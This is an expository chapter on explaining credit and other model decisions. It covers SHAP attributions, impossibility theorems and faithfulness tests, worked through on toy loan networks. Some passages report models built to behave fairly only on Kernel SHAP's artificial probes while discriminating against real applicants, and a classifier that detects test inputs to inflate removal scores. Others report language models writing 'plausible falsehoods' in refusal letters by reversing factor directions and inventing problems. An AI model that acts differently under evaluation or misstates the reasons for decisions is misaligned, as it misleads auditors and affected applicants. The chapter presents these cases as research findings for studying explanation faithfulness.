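Some writers think this loss is unavoidable. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a mortgage system that feeds a hundred descriptors of an applicant into a neural network. An explanation that listed every descriptor and every network weight would be of little use, so the system reports only the one or two most important descriptors. That explanation is inaccurate, because the others also contributed and the decision might have been different without them. Yampolskiy concludes that for certain decisions of an intelligent system, no explanation can be both 100% accurate and comprehensible. The claim mainly concerns superintelligent systems, and Yampolskiy accepts that simple systems in narrow domains, such as a tic-tac-toe program, can be fully explained.

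The mortgage example is sound but limited. In the hundred-factor case above, the top four factors alone would give a score of 1.2, and the bank would lend. To argue from this example to an impossibility, Yampolskiy compares explanation to lossless compression, which shortens a file so that a program can restore it exactly. A useful explanation must be simpler than the full model but keep everything relevant to the decision. Any combination of model and data can be written as a number, and no method can shorten every number without loss. For example, there are 1,024 strings of ten binary digits but only 1,023 shorter strings, counting the empty one, so at least one of the 1,024 cannot have its own shorter code.

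This proves that some strings are incompressible, but not that any particular network's decision is. The refusal in the hundred-factor case has an exact and simple explanation: these four factors add 0.3 each, the other ninety-six add 0.05 each, and the limit is 4. Shortness is also a poor measure of how easy an explanation is to understand. Nobody can read a compressed file, though it is shorter than the original text, and a proof that spells out every step is easier to follow than a terse one.

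An accurate explanation of one decision also need not reproduce the whole model. The "either suffices" network of the previous section refuses everyone with a low income, whatever their other inputs. "You have a low income, and we refuse everyone with a low income" is therefore completely true, easy to understand and enough to derive the refusal. It omits that high debt would also have been enough. Whether that omission makes the explanation inaccurate depends on what the applicant wants to know, and we cannot settle that with the compression argument.

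Yampolskiy considers the objection that an AI could make only decisions it can explain, and answers that such an AI would not always make the best decision. This answer assumes that the best decision sometimes has no comprehensible explanation, which is the point in dispute.

Counting supports a weaker conclusion, that almost none of the possible rules for accepting or refusing applicants has an exact description that fits on a page. A hundred yes-or-no descriptors allow 2¹⁰⁰ different applicants, and so 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰ different rules. A page of 3,000 characters, at eight bits each, can hold at most 2²⁴⁰⁰⁰ different texts. An unordered list of four factors out of a hundred can take only about 3.9 million forms, so it can distinguish far fewer rules. But training does not pick a rule at random, so these counts do not settle whether a particular trained network has a short, exact description.

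### How lenders compute reason codes

Reason codes are the standard short reasons on a refusal notice, such as too many recent credit inquiries. American lenders generally have to give specific reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. A traditional scorecard adds up points for each characteristic, so the lender can simply compare the applicant's points with a reference applicant's and report the largest shortfalls. Calculating the reasons is harder when inputs interact, as income and debt do in two of the loan networks above.

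*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for such models, developed at the bank Wells Fargo. The lender compares the declined applicant D with a reference applicant A whom the model would accept. The model's output f is the log-odds of default, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment. Shapley values, with A as the baseline, then divide the gap f(D) − f(A) among the inputs.

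Nair and colleagues illustrate the method with a neural network trained on simulated credit-card data with ten inputs. The lender declines anyone whose predicted probability of default is above 25%. The reference applicant, at the 75th percentile of every input, has a predicted probability of 1.6%, while one declined applicant has a predicted probability of 29.4%. Length of credit history accounts for 59.5% of the gap between the two, and recent credit inquiries for 31.2%.

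However, the percentages are shares of the distance to a very safe customer, not of the distance to approval. The gap to this reference is 3.24 in log-odds, but the applicant missed the approval threshold by only 0.22, so a smaller improvement than the stated reasons suggest might have been enough. Nair and colleagues list other possible references, including the nearest point at which the model would approve the applicant and the nearest such point reachable by changing only inputs the applicant can control. The first would show the smallest changes needed, but each declined applicant would have a different reference, which may be hard to explain to customers.

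The choice of reference can change the leading reason. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, compared simulated declined applicants with people who had only just passed. They drew the comparison group either at random from those people or from the ones the model treated as most similar to the applicant. The leading reason differed between the two groups for 32% of declined applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula, which they knew because they wrote the simulation, changed it for only about 7%, so in this simulation the choice of comparison group mattered much more than the model's accuracy.

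In the case they describe in detail, chosen because the change was unusually large, the applicant had a recent serious late payment and was using 53% of the available credit. The random group was also using 53% on average, so credit use contributed almost nothing and late payments ranked first among the reasons. Everyone in the similar group had paid late at some point, but the group was using only 27%, and credit use ranked first. According to Sudjianto and Burakov, the official interpretations of the American rules describe comparisons both with all applicants and with those at or slightly above the passing score.

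### Merging and dropping factors

Credit data often contain several measures of the same thing. In the simulation by Nair and colleagues, three of the ten inputs concern overdue payments. Changing one of them without the others can create an unrealistic applicant, so Nair and colleagues also compute attributions for groups of related inputs. For a second declined applicant, with a default probability of 85.8%, the largest shares of the gap were:

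| Rank | Separate inputs | Merged inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accounts 30 days overdue, 31.3% | Overdue payments, 75.7% |
| 2 | Amount overdue, 28.9% | Length of credit history, 30.2% |
| 3 | Length of credit history, 26.5% | |
| 4 | Accounts 60 days overdue, 16.6% | |

The shares add up to more than 100% because other inputs counted in the applicant's favour. Without merging, three of the four reasons would be nearly the same. Merging frees space on the list but discards the detail within each group. Sudjianto and Burakov merge a customer's credit limit, balance and utilisation, because utilisation is the balance divided by the limit. The lender cannot tell from the merged score whether to write that the balance is too high, the limit too low or the utilisation too high.

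Sometimes an input already reflects other facts before the model uses it. The data used by Pratama and Tseng include a loan grade that depends partly on whether the customer has defaulted before. The model relies on the grade, and the separate record of earlier defaults ranks sixteenth out of 17 inputs. A notice based on the top four inputs would probably not mention earlier defaults, even though they influenced the outcome through the grade. Pratama and Tseng say such a notice may describe the model accurately but still be misleading about the decision.

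Other factors are hard to state because they sound absurd. The applicant with the serious late payment had a credit history of more than 24 years, yet its length counted against them in the comparison with the random group. Sudjianto and Burakov had built the simulation so that a short history lowers the risk for customers who use much of their credit. "Your credit history is too long" would accurately describe the calculation, but few lenders would want to send it. Only late payments and length of history counted against this applicant, so a lender who left out the second would give late payments as the only reason. Nair and colleagues would prevent many such cases by training the network so that, when experts agree on an input's effect, risk can only rise or only fall as that input increases.

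### Second models that write the reasons

The methods so far start from the model's response to changed inputs. Some systems instead have a second model justify the decision from the input and output alone. *Modular Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems* (van Bekkum, de Boer and colleagues, 2021) catalogues this design as "rational reconstruction". For example, a trained network labels an image and passes the image and label to a logic program, which searches its background knowledge for a reason why the label fits. The paper states that this justification is unrelated to the network's inner workings. Two networks that gave an image the same label for different reasons would get the same justification.

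Upol Ehsan, Mark Riedl and their colleagues trained a second model on human speech instead. For *Rationalization*, twelve people thought aloud while they played *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. The researchers used the resulting 225 pairs of actions and spoken reasons to write a grammar that could generate many similar sentences. They then trained a translation network to produce such a sentence from a move and the game states before and after it. The network did not receive the values the game-playing agent used to choose its moves.

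The translation network produced a sentence that matched the grammar's rule for the situation in 69% to 80% of test moves, depending on the map. Always using the most common kind of sentence would have matched in at most 20%. These figures measure how well the network imitated the human-based sentences, not whether its sentences agreed with the agent's reasons. In a second experiment, people watched three agents play identically and found the one that gave human-like reasons more satisfying than the one that only announced its moves or the one that displayed numbers. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) described this first phase as an "existence proof" that generating such rationales was technically feasible.

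A follow-up, *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), considers how much of the game the second model should receive. The agent learned to play from a limited window around the frog. Giving the second model the same window restricts the reasons it can produce, but with a wider view it could cite a car outside the agent's window.

### What language models omit, add and invent

Recent systems usually combine the two approaches by having a program compute attributions and a language model turn the top few into prose. Researchers can then compare the prose with the attributions line by line. Van den Bulck and colleagues did this for five language models and four data sets on credit, employment and education. Each model received the person's details and the top three SHAP factors, and had to write an explanation of an unfavourable decision.

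The models left out very few of the top three factors but sometimes got their direction wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated the direction correctly 98.6% of the time, GPT-4.1 94.4% and GPT-4o mini 71.2%. In 86% of these errors, the model presented a factor that had helped the person as a reason for the decision against them. For example, one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour, yet GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. The researchers call such statements "plausible falsehoods", which fit common expectations and so give a reader little reason to doubt them.

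An earlier step can cause a later error. For the students whose top three factors were all favourable, the language model had to explain a bad outcome from a list of good points. Two of the models invented problems, describing students who had never failed a class as having "faced challenges in the past". GPT-4o mini sometimes also changed the facts. It wrote that employees who had received outside job offers had received few, and that this might suggest a lack of confidence.

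Some models also mentioned factors that the predictive model did not use. For some students in poor health, GPT-4o mini wrote that their health affected the outcome, although its instructions said that the prediction did not use health. In law-school rejection letters, Claude Sonnet 4.6 included a true statement that gender and race had played no role for 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white ones. The letters were limited to 250 words, so those with this disclaimer mentioned fewer of the applicant's other characteristics.

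Pratama and Tseng found an omission and reversals in one short explanation. An applicant with an income of $92,000 had asked to borrow the same amount, and the size of the loan was by far the largest factor in a predicted default risk of 94%. The explanation omitted the loan size and gave the applicant's age, income and business plans as reasons for the risk, although all three had lowered it according to the attributions. This is a single case from a small model with 2.7 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how often such failures occur. *NEURON* (2026) reports a better result for a clinical system, whose narratives covered 94% of the total SHAP attribution and scored 0.81 on human-centred criteria, against 0.56 for the raw SHAP values. However, coverage depends only on which factors a narrative mentions, not on whether the narrative gives their direction correctly.

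How well an explanation reads is a poor guide to whether it conveys the attributions. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *From XAI to Stories*, had language models write 660 explanations of forecasts of a household's electricity use, some with SHAP or LIME scores and some without. Other language models rated the explanations out of 5. The average was 4.28 with either method and 4.24 with no attributions, and only the rating for usefulness to experts improved significantly. Hong and Roth found that fluent rewriting can remove most of an explanation's value for predicting a model's answers. Quoting the most influential sentence in a fixed template improved predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points, but the improvement was only about 2 points when GPT-4o mini rewrote the top-ranked evidence as one smooth sentence.

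Automatic checking can remove most of the errors in wording. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) tested this on 100 explanations of the top four SHAP factors, about 30 of which contained a wrong rank, direction or value. In the simplest system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracted each claim from the text, a program compared the claims with the SHAP table, and Claude then rewrote any text with errors. After two rounds, only three explanations still had errors. With an added step to make the text more coherent, the order of the factors became less accurate on four of the five data sets.

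The check relies on the SHAP table being correct and does not test it against the network. If the table held occlusion scores instead, a letter that gave the change of address as the reason for the "either suffices" refusal would pass.

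## Why the same top factors can fit different causal paths

For all three loan networks, the Shapley values are 3 points for low income, 3 for high debt and 2 for the change of address. A letter based on those scores would read the same whichever network the bank used. But the networks combine income and debt differently, so what the applicant would need to do to get the loan depends on which one the bank used.

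### Tracing the signal by intervention

We can find a causal path by changing one input or hidden unit, holding the others fixed and watching the output. An input may affect the output along several paths. *Causal Abstraction* therefore distinguishes an input's total effect from its direct effect and from its indirect effect, which passes through chosen hidden units.

In the two loan networks that contain the hidden unit h, its value is 1 for our applicant, who has both low income and high debt. The table gives the applicant's score after different interventions:

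| Intervention | Both needed | Additive | Either suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Remove low income, hold h at 1 | 8 | (no h) | 2 |
| Keep low income, set h to 0 | 2 | (no h) | 14 |
| Remove low income, let h respond | 2 | 5 | 8 |

In "both needed", income affects the score only through h. Removing low income while h stays at 1 changes nothing, but setting h to 0 lowers the score by 6 points. In "additive", low income affects the score directly. In "either suffices", removing low income removes the 6 points it adds directly, but it also sets h to 0, which removes a 6-point deduction, so the score stays at 8.

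"Either suffices" also illustrates a problem that *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes. Changing this applicant's income changes h, and changing h changes the score, but changing the income does not change the score. Someone who tested the two links separately and combined the results would wrongly conclude that changing the income changes the score.

### What the applicant should change

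The bank approves anyone who scores 4 or less. Here is what would happen if our applicant corrected one or two of the three factors:

| Correction | Both needed | Additive | Either suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income only, or debt only | 2, approved | 5, refused | 8, refused |
| Address only | 6, refused | 6, refused | 6, refused |
| Address and either income or debt | 0, approved | 3, approved | 6, refused |
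| Income and debt | 2, approved | 2, approved | 2, approved |

The applicant cannot tell from the list of factors what to change. Under "both needed", a higher income is enough to change the decision. Under "additive", it still leaves the applicant one point over the limit, so they would also have to pay down the debt or wait until the move is no longer recent. Under "either suffices", a higher income helps only if the debt comes down too.

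Different causal paths can produce the same Shapley value because the value is an average. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that the effect of changing one input is only one of the amounts that go into its Shapley value. For this applicant's low income, that effect is 6, 3 or 0 points, depending on the network, while the Shapley value is always 3. In the "both needed" and "either suffices" networks, removing low income never lowers anybody's score by 3.

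An attribution can also mislead people about how changing an input would affect the score. Kumar and colleagues take a model with one input, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², whose average output over the population is 0. A person with x = 1 gets the highest possible score, 2, and any change to x would lower it. But the input's Shapley value is +2 and the average x is 0, so this person might conclude that having a high x helped and that a higher one would help more.

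Even a complete what-if table does not determine the causal path. We could rebuild "either suffices" around a different hidden unit, k = ReLU(1 − L − D), which is 1 only for someone with neither low income nor high debt. The formula 6 − 6k + 2A then gives all eight possible applicants the same scores as before. Income now affects the score only through k, and there are no longer two effects that cancel. The difference does not affect applicants, but a developer who wanted to stop the network from using income would have to change different weights in each version. The table is behaviourally faithful to both versions, so we can tell them apart only by intervening on the hidden units.

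### Factors that combine or back each other up

In "both needed", low income and high debt raise the score only together. Kumar and colleagues analyse a more extreme case, a model that multiplies together independent inputs that each average zero. Every input then gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value. If the inputs are 1, 2 and 10, the output is 20 and each gets about 6.7. Yet lowering the first input by one reduces the output to 0, while lowering the third by one reduces it only to 18.

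Kumar and colleagues connect this to the linearity of Shapley values, which suits models that add up their inputs. They argue that for other models, Shapley values can be no more useful for finding which changes matter most than a rule that gives the same score to every input the model uses. This seems too strong as a general claim, because when a model's inputs interact only weakly, its Shapley values will be close to the effects of real changes. But the scores don't show how strong the interactions are.

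In the opposite structure, "either suffices", each factor is a backup for the other. Philosophers call this overdetermination, where an effect has several causes at once and any of them would have been enough. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* argues that methods that change one thing at a time systematically miss such causes, as occlusion does when it assigns zero to both income and debt.

Shapley values give credit to backups but do not distinguish them from components that are required. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) gives a minimal example with two identical models as the players. Either model alone produces the full payoff of 1, so removing one of them does not change the payoff, yet each gets a Shapley value of one half. Each would also get one half if the payoff required both models.

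Backups also exist inside networks. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes self-repair in language models, where removing a part that has a large direct effect on the output can change the output little because other parts compensate.

### Correlated inputs

Explanations can also credit an input that the network ignores. For example, a network might receive an applicant's income and district but use only income, giving a score of 1 if it is low and 0 otherwise. Suppose half of applicants have low incomes, half live in poor districts, and the two facts match for 90% of applicants. A low-income applicant from a poor district then scores 0.5 above the average. The marginal version of SHAP attributes all 0.5 to income. The conditional version attributes 0.3 to income and 0.2 to the district, because applicants from poor districts are more likely to have low incomes. *Manifold Restricted Interventional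 Shapley Values* (2023) uses an example of this form to argue that the conditional version can mislead.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) found the same effect in health records. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years using age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but left out body mass index. Conditional SHAP still gave body mass index some credit, while marginal SHAP gave it none.

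Chen and colleagues then tested which version would help loan applicants more. They trained a model on data from the lending site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by their scores and set them to their average values in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. Some of the places in the conditional ranking went to features that the model barely used.

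The conditional version did better when the aim was to learn about the world. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined how cancer patients responded to a drug, it found more of the 40 than the marginal version did. Credit for an unused input can also be a warning that a network is relying on stand-ins for a characteristic its developers excluded. Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the question. Our applicant is asking about the bank's network, so the marginal version fits better.

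Copying a column of data can also change the scores in the conditional version. Suppose that low income and high debt are both rare and unrelated among the bank's customers. In "both needed", the conditional scores for our applicant are then about 3 each. If the bank's records list high debt twice under different names, income gets about 4 and each debt entry about 1, according to formulas that Kumar and colleagues derive. Income now clearly ranks first, although the network's computation has not changed.

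When two inputs carry nearly the same information, a network can learn to rely on either, and chance may decide which. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, describe a credit model that receives both income and the ratio of debt to income. Across retrainings with different random seeds, income can rank as the most important input about half the time and the ratio the other half. They found unstable rankings of this kind in 68% of 77 public data sets.

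They also prove that no ranking can reflect each model correctly, stay the same after retraining and put every pair of inputs in order. If two retrained models use the inputs in opposite orders, a correct ranking has to change between them, and a ranking that stays the same is wrong for one of them. They propose averaging the scores over 25 or more models and reporting a tie between inputs with equivalent roles. The average is stable, but it could score income and the debt ratio equally even if the bank's own model relies almost entirely on one of them.

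### Inputs that never occur

The marginal version avoids crediting unused inputs, but it relies on unrealistic combinations of inputs, which can distort the scores in other ways. Kumar and colleagues mention data in which one column is the product of two others. Changing one of these three columns alone usually produces a row that breaks this rule, and the model has learned nothing about such rows.

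In this example, the bank's low-income customers are exactly the ones who recently moved. We add a hidden unit u = ReLU(A − L) to "additive" and let it contribute 6u to the score. The unit is 1 only for someone who has moved but does not have a low income. The bank has no such customer, so u is always 0 and no customer's score changes. But a program that switches inputs off separately will run the network on this imaginary person. With the all-zero baseline, adding u changes our applicant's Shapley values from 3 to 0 for income and from 2 to 5 for the address, while debt stays at 3, so low income is no longer among the reasons given.

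A what-if test has the same problem. Correcting our applicant's income alone activates u and raises the score to 11. The activation of u would matter to an applicant who got a raise, but it played no part in the refusal.

Developers can exploit this. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and others built models that discriminated against real people but behaved differently on the artificial cases that Kernel SHAP creates, so that the explanations looked fair.

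### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that these failures extend beyond unusual examples. Their main theorem concerns someone who sees only the attributions for one prediction and wants to know how the model behaves when input j changes slightly, by at most δ. This person uses some rule to choose between two candidate answers, for instance that raising the input raises the output or that it lowers it.

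The specificity of the rule is the probability that it picks the first answer when the first is true. The sensitivity is the probability that it picks the second when the second is true. Both figures refer to the model on which the rule does worst. The theorem says that, for every rule,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives one half for each. Always picking the first answer gives a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0. Both strategies add up to 1, and no rule based on the attributions can guarantee more. The theorem has three conditions:

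- The attribution method is complete and linear, as SHAP and integrated gradients are.
- The input is continuous, and the baseline includes some values of it outside the range in question.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour inside that range with straight-line segments outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

A model with one input is enough to show how the proof works. Let the baseline be 0 and the applicant's value 1. By completeness, the attribution must be f(1) − f(0). Suppose two models both have f(0) = −1 and f(1) = 1, so each has an attribution of 2. Between 0.8 and 1.2, the first model follows f(x) = x and the second follows f(x) = 2 − x. A straight line connects each segment to −1 at the baseline. Raising the input slightly above 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's, but their attributions are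 identical.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that this construction works for any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution. They keep the model fixed near the applicant and adjust it elsewhere until its average over the baseline has the value that completeness requires. Linearity extends the argument to many inputs, since in a sum of one-input functions each input gets the attribution of its own function. A rule that uses only attributions must therefore treat the two models alike. Two models can also behave identically near the applicant and have completely different attributions.

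The theorem implies that a positive attribution does not guarantee that raising the input will raise the score, which matters for recourse, or finding out what to change to get a better outcome. An attribution of zero also does not guarantee that the model ignores a spurious feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray that should not affect the diagnosis. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's measure of patient survival.

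The theorem is about worst cases, so attributions could still be a good guide to most models. Bilodeau and colleagues first address this with simple one-input models of the form axⁿ − x, where a is drawn at random from a normal distribution. For suitable baselines, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time.

They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets. They changed individual features by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the attributions had indicated the direction in which the output changed, and whether the attributions had identified the features with large effects. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the tests. Plain gradients and LIME, which are not complete, sometimes did much better on tabular data. No method did well on images, where each feature was a single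 pixel. SHAP scores can evidently reveal as little about networks trained in the ordinary way as about the constructed ones, at least for questions about small changes to one feature.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems do not apply if the user already knows that the model is simple. An applicant who knew that the bank used "additive" could subtract 3 from 8 and correctly predict a score of 5. The theorems also do not cover conditional SHAP, for which Bilodeau and colleagues expect similar results but have no proof. They do not strictly cover yes-or-no inputs like those of the loan networks either, although the what-if table shows the same kind of failure.

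*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines how much we must already know about a model for an explanation to be informative, meaning that it rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases that the prediction alone would have allowed. SHAP is informative for decision trees with a known maximum depth, but not for trees of unlimited depth. A tree of depth K can give at most 2ᴷ different outputs, which limits how its predictions can vary. A tree of unlimited depth can fit any predictions on a finite set of other applicants without changing this applicant's score or SHAP values.

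It helps to tell the recipient how simple the model is, but not to give more explanations, since the negative result holds for any finite number of them. The standard for informativeness is strict, because an explanation counts as uninformative even if it makes some patterns much less likely without excluding them. Günther and colleagues leave such probable conclusions to future work and accept that uninformative explanations can be useful hints when developers look for faults in a model.

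The gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to very small changes in an input. SHAP and integrated gradients can fail even at this, since they also depend on how the model behaves at a distant baseline.

Querying the model directly is the most reliable alternative to attributions. For the loan networks, eight runs are enough to answer every what-if question. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a guarantee for continuous inputs when the limit on how steeply the output can change is known. In one example, a user tests whether changing ten features by 5% can change the output by more than 1%. With about 20,000 runs, the test detects such an effect more than 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features tested. The theorem still applies to SHAP and integrated gradients when the steepness limit is known, so the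 improvement comes from the queries.

### Higher-order Shapley values

Another way out is to report interactions separately. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, define n-Shapley values, which give a score to every group of up to n inputs. Ordinary Shapley values are the case n = 1. With n = 2 and the all-zero baseline, the scores for our applicant are:

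| Factor or pair | Both needed | Additive | Either suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| High debt | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Change of address | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Low income with high debt | 6 | 0 | −6 |

The three explanations are now different, and they give the right what-if answers. Removing low income removes its own score and the score of the pair, which lowers the total by 6, 3 or 0 points. Bordt and von Luxburg also show how the ordinary Shapley value hides this:

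φᵢ = fᵢ + ½ Σ fᵢⱼ + ⅓ Σ fᵢⱼₖ + …

Here fᵢ is what input i contributes alone, fᵢⱼ is what it contributes jointly with input j, and so on. The formula splits each joint contribution equally among the inputs involved. For low income, this gives 0 + 3, 3 + 0 and 6 − 3, which all equal 3.

n-Shapley values recover a model's terms exactly if none of its interactions involves more than n inputs. For marginal SHAP this holds even when the inputs are correlated, while conditional SHAP requires independent inputs. The recovered terms describe the model's output, not its internal steps, so they are the same whether "either suffices" is built on h or on k. They also hold only for the applicant being explained. Günther and colleagues show that SHAP can recover every term of an additive model for one person and still be uninformative about the model's predictions for others.

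Including interactions between inputs makes the explanation much longer. Ten inputs have 10 ordinary Shapley values. Adding pairs brings the total to 55, adding groups of three brings it to 175, and covering all possible interactions brings it to 1,023. Interactions among many inputs are also hard to estimate. In tests with artificial functions, Bordt and von Luxburg could measure a three-way interaction precisely, but could only detect a seven-way interaction, even with up to a million samples. With too few samples, the estimates showed smaller interactions that did not exist.

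Real models can need these high orders. A random forest that Bordt and von Luxburg trained to predict people's income relied on interactions among many inputs. After hearing von Luxburg present the result, Jessica Hullman concluded that the guarantees hold for simple models, where we hardly need explanations, and give little help with deep networks. Günther and colleagues similarly conjecture that only simple functions can have useful explanations of this kind for every case.

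A model with many interactions can still be easy to explain. Bordt and von Luxburg found especially high-order interactions in a nearest-neighbour classifier, which classifies a case by looking up the most similar past cases. A list of its interaction terms would be unreadable, but we can explain any of its decisions by showing the past cases it used.

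## How faithfulness is tested

Nobody can check a stated reason by tracing the causal path through a large network, so researchers test explanations indirectly. They remove the named factors and watch the output, run the explanation program on a network with random weights, or set up a case where they already know the right answer.

### Removal tests

If a bank gives the real reasons for a refusal, taking those factors away should lower the risk score a lot. Keeping only those factors should leave it almost as high. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, defines a measure for each expectation:

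- comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the named factors)
- sufficiency gap = f(x) − f(x with only the named factors)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and a small sufficiency gap. Our loan applicant scores 8 in all three loan networks. In the table, each cell gives the comprehensiveness first and then the gap:

| Named factors | Both needed | Additive | Either suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
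| Income | 6, 8 | 3, 5 | 0, 2 |
| Income and debt | 6, 2 | 6, 2 | 6, 2 |
| Income and address | 8, 6 | 5, 3 | 2, 0 |

The results for "income" depend on how the network combines income with debt, but the results for "income and debt" are the same for all three networks, because the networks agree whenever both factors are present and whenever both are absent. A bank that tested "low income and high debt" would get results of 6 and 2 and still not know whether a raise alone would reverse the refusal.

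A good result is evidence of behavioural faithfulness only for the edited applications the tester tried. It is not evidence of mechanistic faithfulness, because the two versions of "either suffices" in the previous section get the same results.

The two measures can also rank explanations differently. Suppose the refusal letter has room for two reasons. In "both needed", "income and address" does better on comprehensiveness (8 against 6), but "income and debt" does better on the sufficiency gap (2 against 6, where smaller is better). In "either suffices", both rankings are reversed.

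For text, the output is usually the probability of the predicted class, and the program deletes words. *ERASER* deletes the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn, averages the results and compares them with those for randomly ranked words. On a set of reading-comprehension questions, LIME's rankings had a comprehensiveness of 0.213, against 0.029 for random ones. Rankings by attention, the weights that a network uses to combine information from different words, scored 0.036, so they were less faithful than LIME's by this test. They were more plausible, however, because they agreed better with the words that people had marked as relevant (0.244 against 0.208 for LIME).

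Both measures remain in use. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) applies them to LIME and Kernel SHAP explanations of language models. It cites an earlier comparison of six measures, in which these two gave better scores to the more faithful explanations and took little computation.

### Unnatural inputs and retraining

Removal tests share a weakness with LIME: the output may change because the edited text is strange, whether or not the missing words mattered.

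*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) exploits this weakness with a method that detects the cut-down texts the test creates and changes the classifier's output only for those. On articles about medical trials, LIME's comprehensiveness score rose from 0.16 to 0.66, and the score for randomly ranked words rose from 0.05 to 0.65. The classifier's performance on normal articles stayed the same. Ordinary classifiers aren't built to do this, but the experiment shows that a high score can come entirely from how a network behaves on cut-down texts.

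A tester can look for replacements that disturb the network less. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) studied networks that process the words, word positions and page images of documents such as forms and receipts. Each kind of input needs its own replacement value. The researchers replaced between 10% and 80% of a document's parts, chosen at random, with different combinations of these values and measured how well the network still performed. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises explanations directly for removal scores on images. It evaluates them with two kinds of replacement, because the choice of replacement might affect the results.

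*Hide&Seek* (2026) recommends drawing the replacements from cases that match the remaining inputs. If the edited inputs then have the same distribution as real ones, a network cannot distinguish them from real ones. But this can prevent the test from removing anything. Suppose again that the bank's low-income customers are exactly the ones who recently moved. To remove our applicant's low income, the program draws a replacement from customers with high debt and a recent move, all of whom have low incomes. It puts back the value it deleted, so the comprehensiveness of "income" is 0 in every network.

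Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed another remedy in 2019, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The tester removes the top-ranked factors from every example, trains a new network on what is left and measures how far its accuracy falls. Because the new network is trained on examples with missing factors, its accuracy doesn't fall merely because such inputs are unfamiliar. The tester has to train a network for each fraction removed, whereas *ERASER* reuses the existing one.

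However, the new network is not the one that refused the loan. At the bank where low income and a recent move always go together, a network trained without income can use the address instead and lose no accuracy. Income would then appear unimportant in the test, even if the original network had relied on it alone.

### Whether the measures agree

Other measures test the attributions themselves instead of a short list. Infidelity makes a series of changes to the input and uses the attributions to predict each change in the output. It then averages the squared errors. For yes-or-no factors this is

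infidelity = average over removed sets S of (sum of φᵢ for i in S − [f(x) − f(x without S)])²

The result depends on which sets of factors the tester removes. In "both needed", occlusion gives the applicant's factors 6, 6 and 2, and SHAP gives them 3, 3 and 2. If the tester removes one factor at a time, occlusion has an infidelity of 0 and SHAP has 6. If the tester removes each of the seven possible sets in turn, occlusion has 10.3 and SHAP has 5.1, so SHAP is the more faithful method.

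Some measures are too easy to pass. As Sarpong and Commey note, methods that are complete by design trivially pass a test of completeness.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves that any two of infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank two explanations in opposite orders. It recommends choosing a measure that suits the purpose of the explanation, using a refused loan as an example. A short credit history and high credit use together add 4 to the applicant's log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values divide the 4 equally between credit history and credit use, giving each 2, so a refusal letter that gives two reasons lists late payments and recent inquiries.

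That letter has a comprehensiveness of 5.5 and a sufficiency gap of 4. A letter that named credit use and late payments would have a comprehensiveness of 7 but a sufficiency gap of 6.5. If the record of credit use is wrong, correcting it would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either reason in the Shapley letter would, but the Shapley letter doesn't prompt the applicant to check it. The paper treats this as a weakness of Shapley rankings for letters meant to help people find errors. It does not conclude that lenders should rank factors by the effect of correcting each one alone, because that rule gives no weight to factors that can substitute for each other.

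Saifullah and colleagues compared 13 explanation methods on eight data sets and four models. Five of their faithfulness measures, including sufficiency, ranked the methods in similar orders. All five change parts of the input and track how the output changes, so they could share the same errors. Two other measures, infidelity and monotonicity, did not agree with any of the others. Infidelity gave almost all the methods the same score, and monotonicity is a pass-or-fail test that the methods nearly always failed.

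Occlusion was among the best methods on faithfulness. It computes its scores by removing inputs, which probably helps it in tests that also remove inputs. The three best methods overall still produced different explanations of the same network. When the network sorted scanned documents by type, an attention-based method placed up to 80% of the most important features in the page image, while integrated gradients placed most of them in the text.

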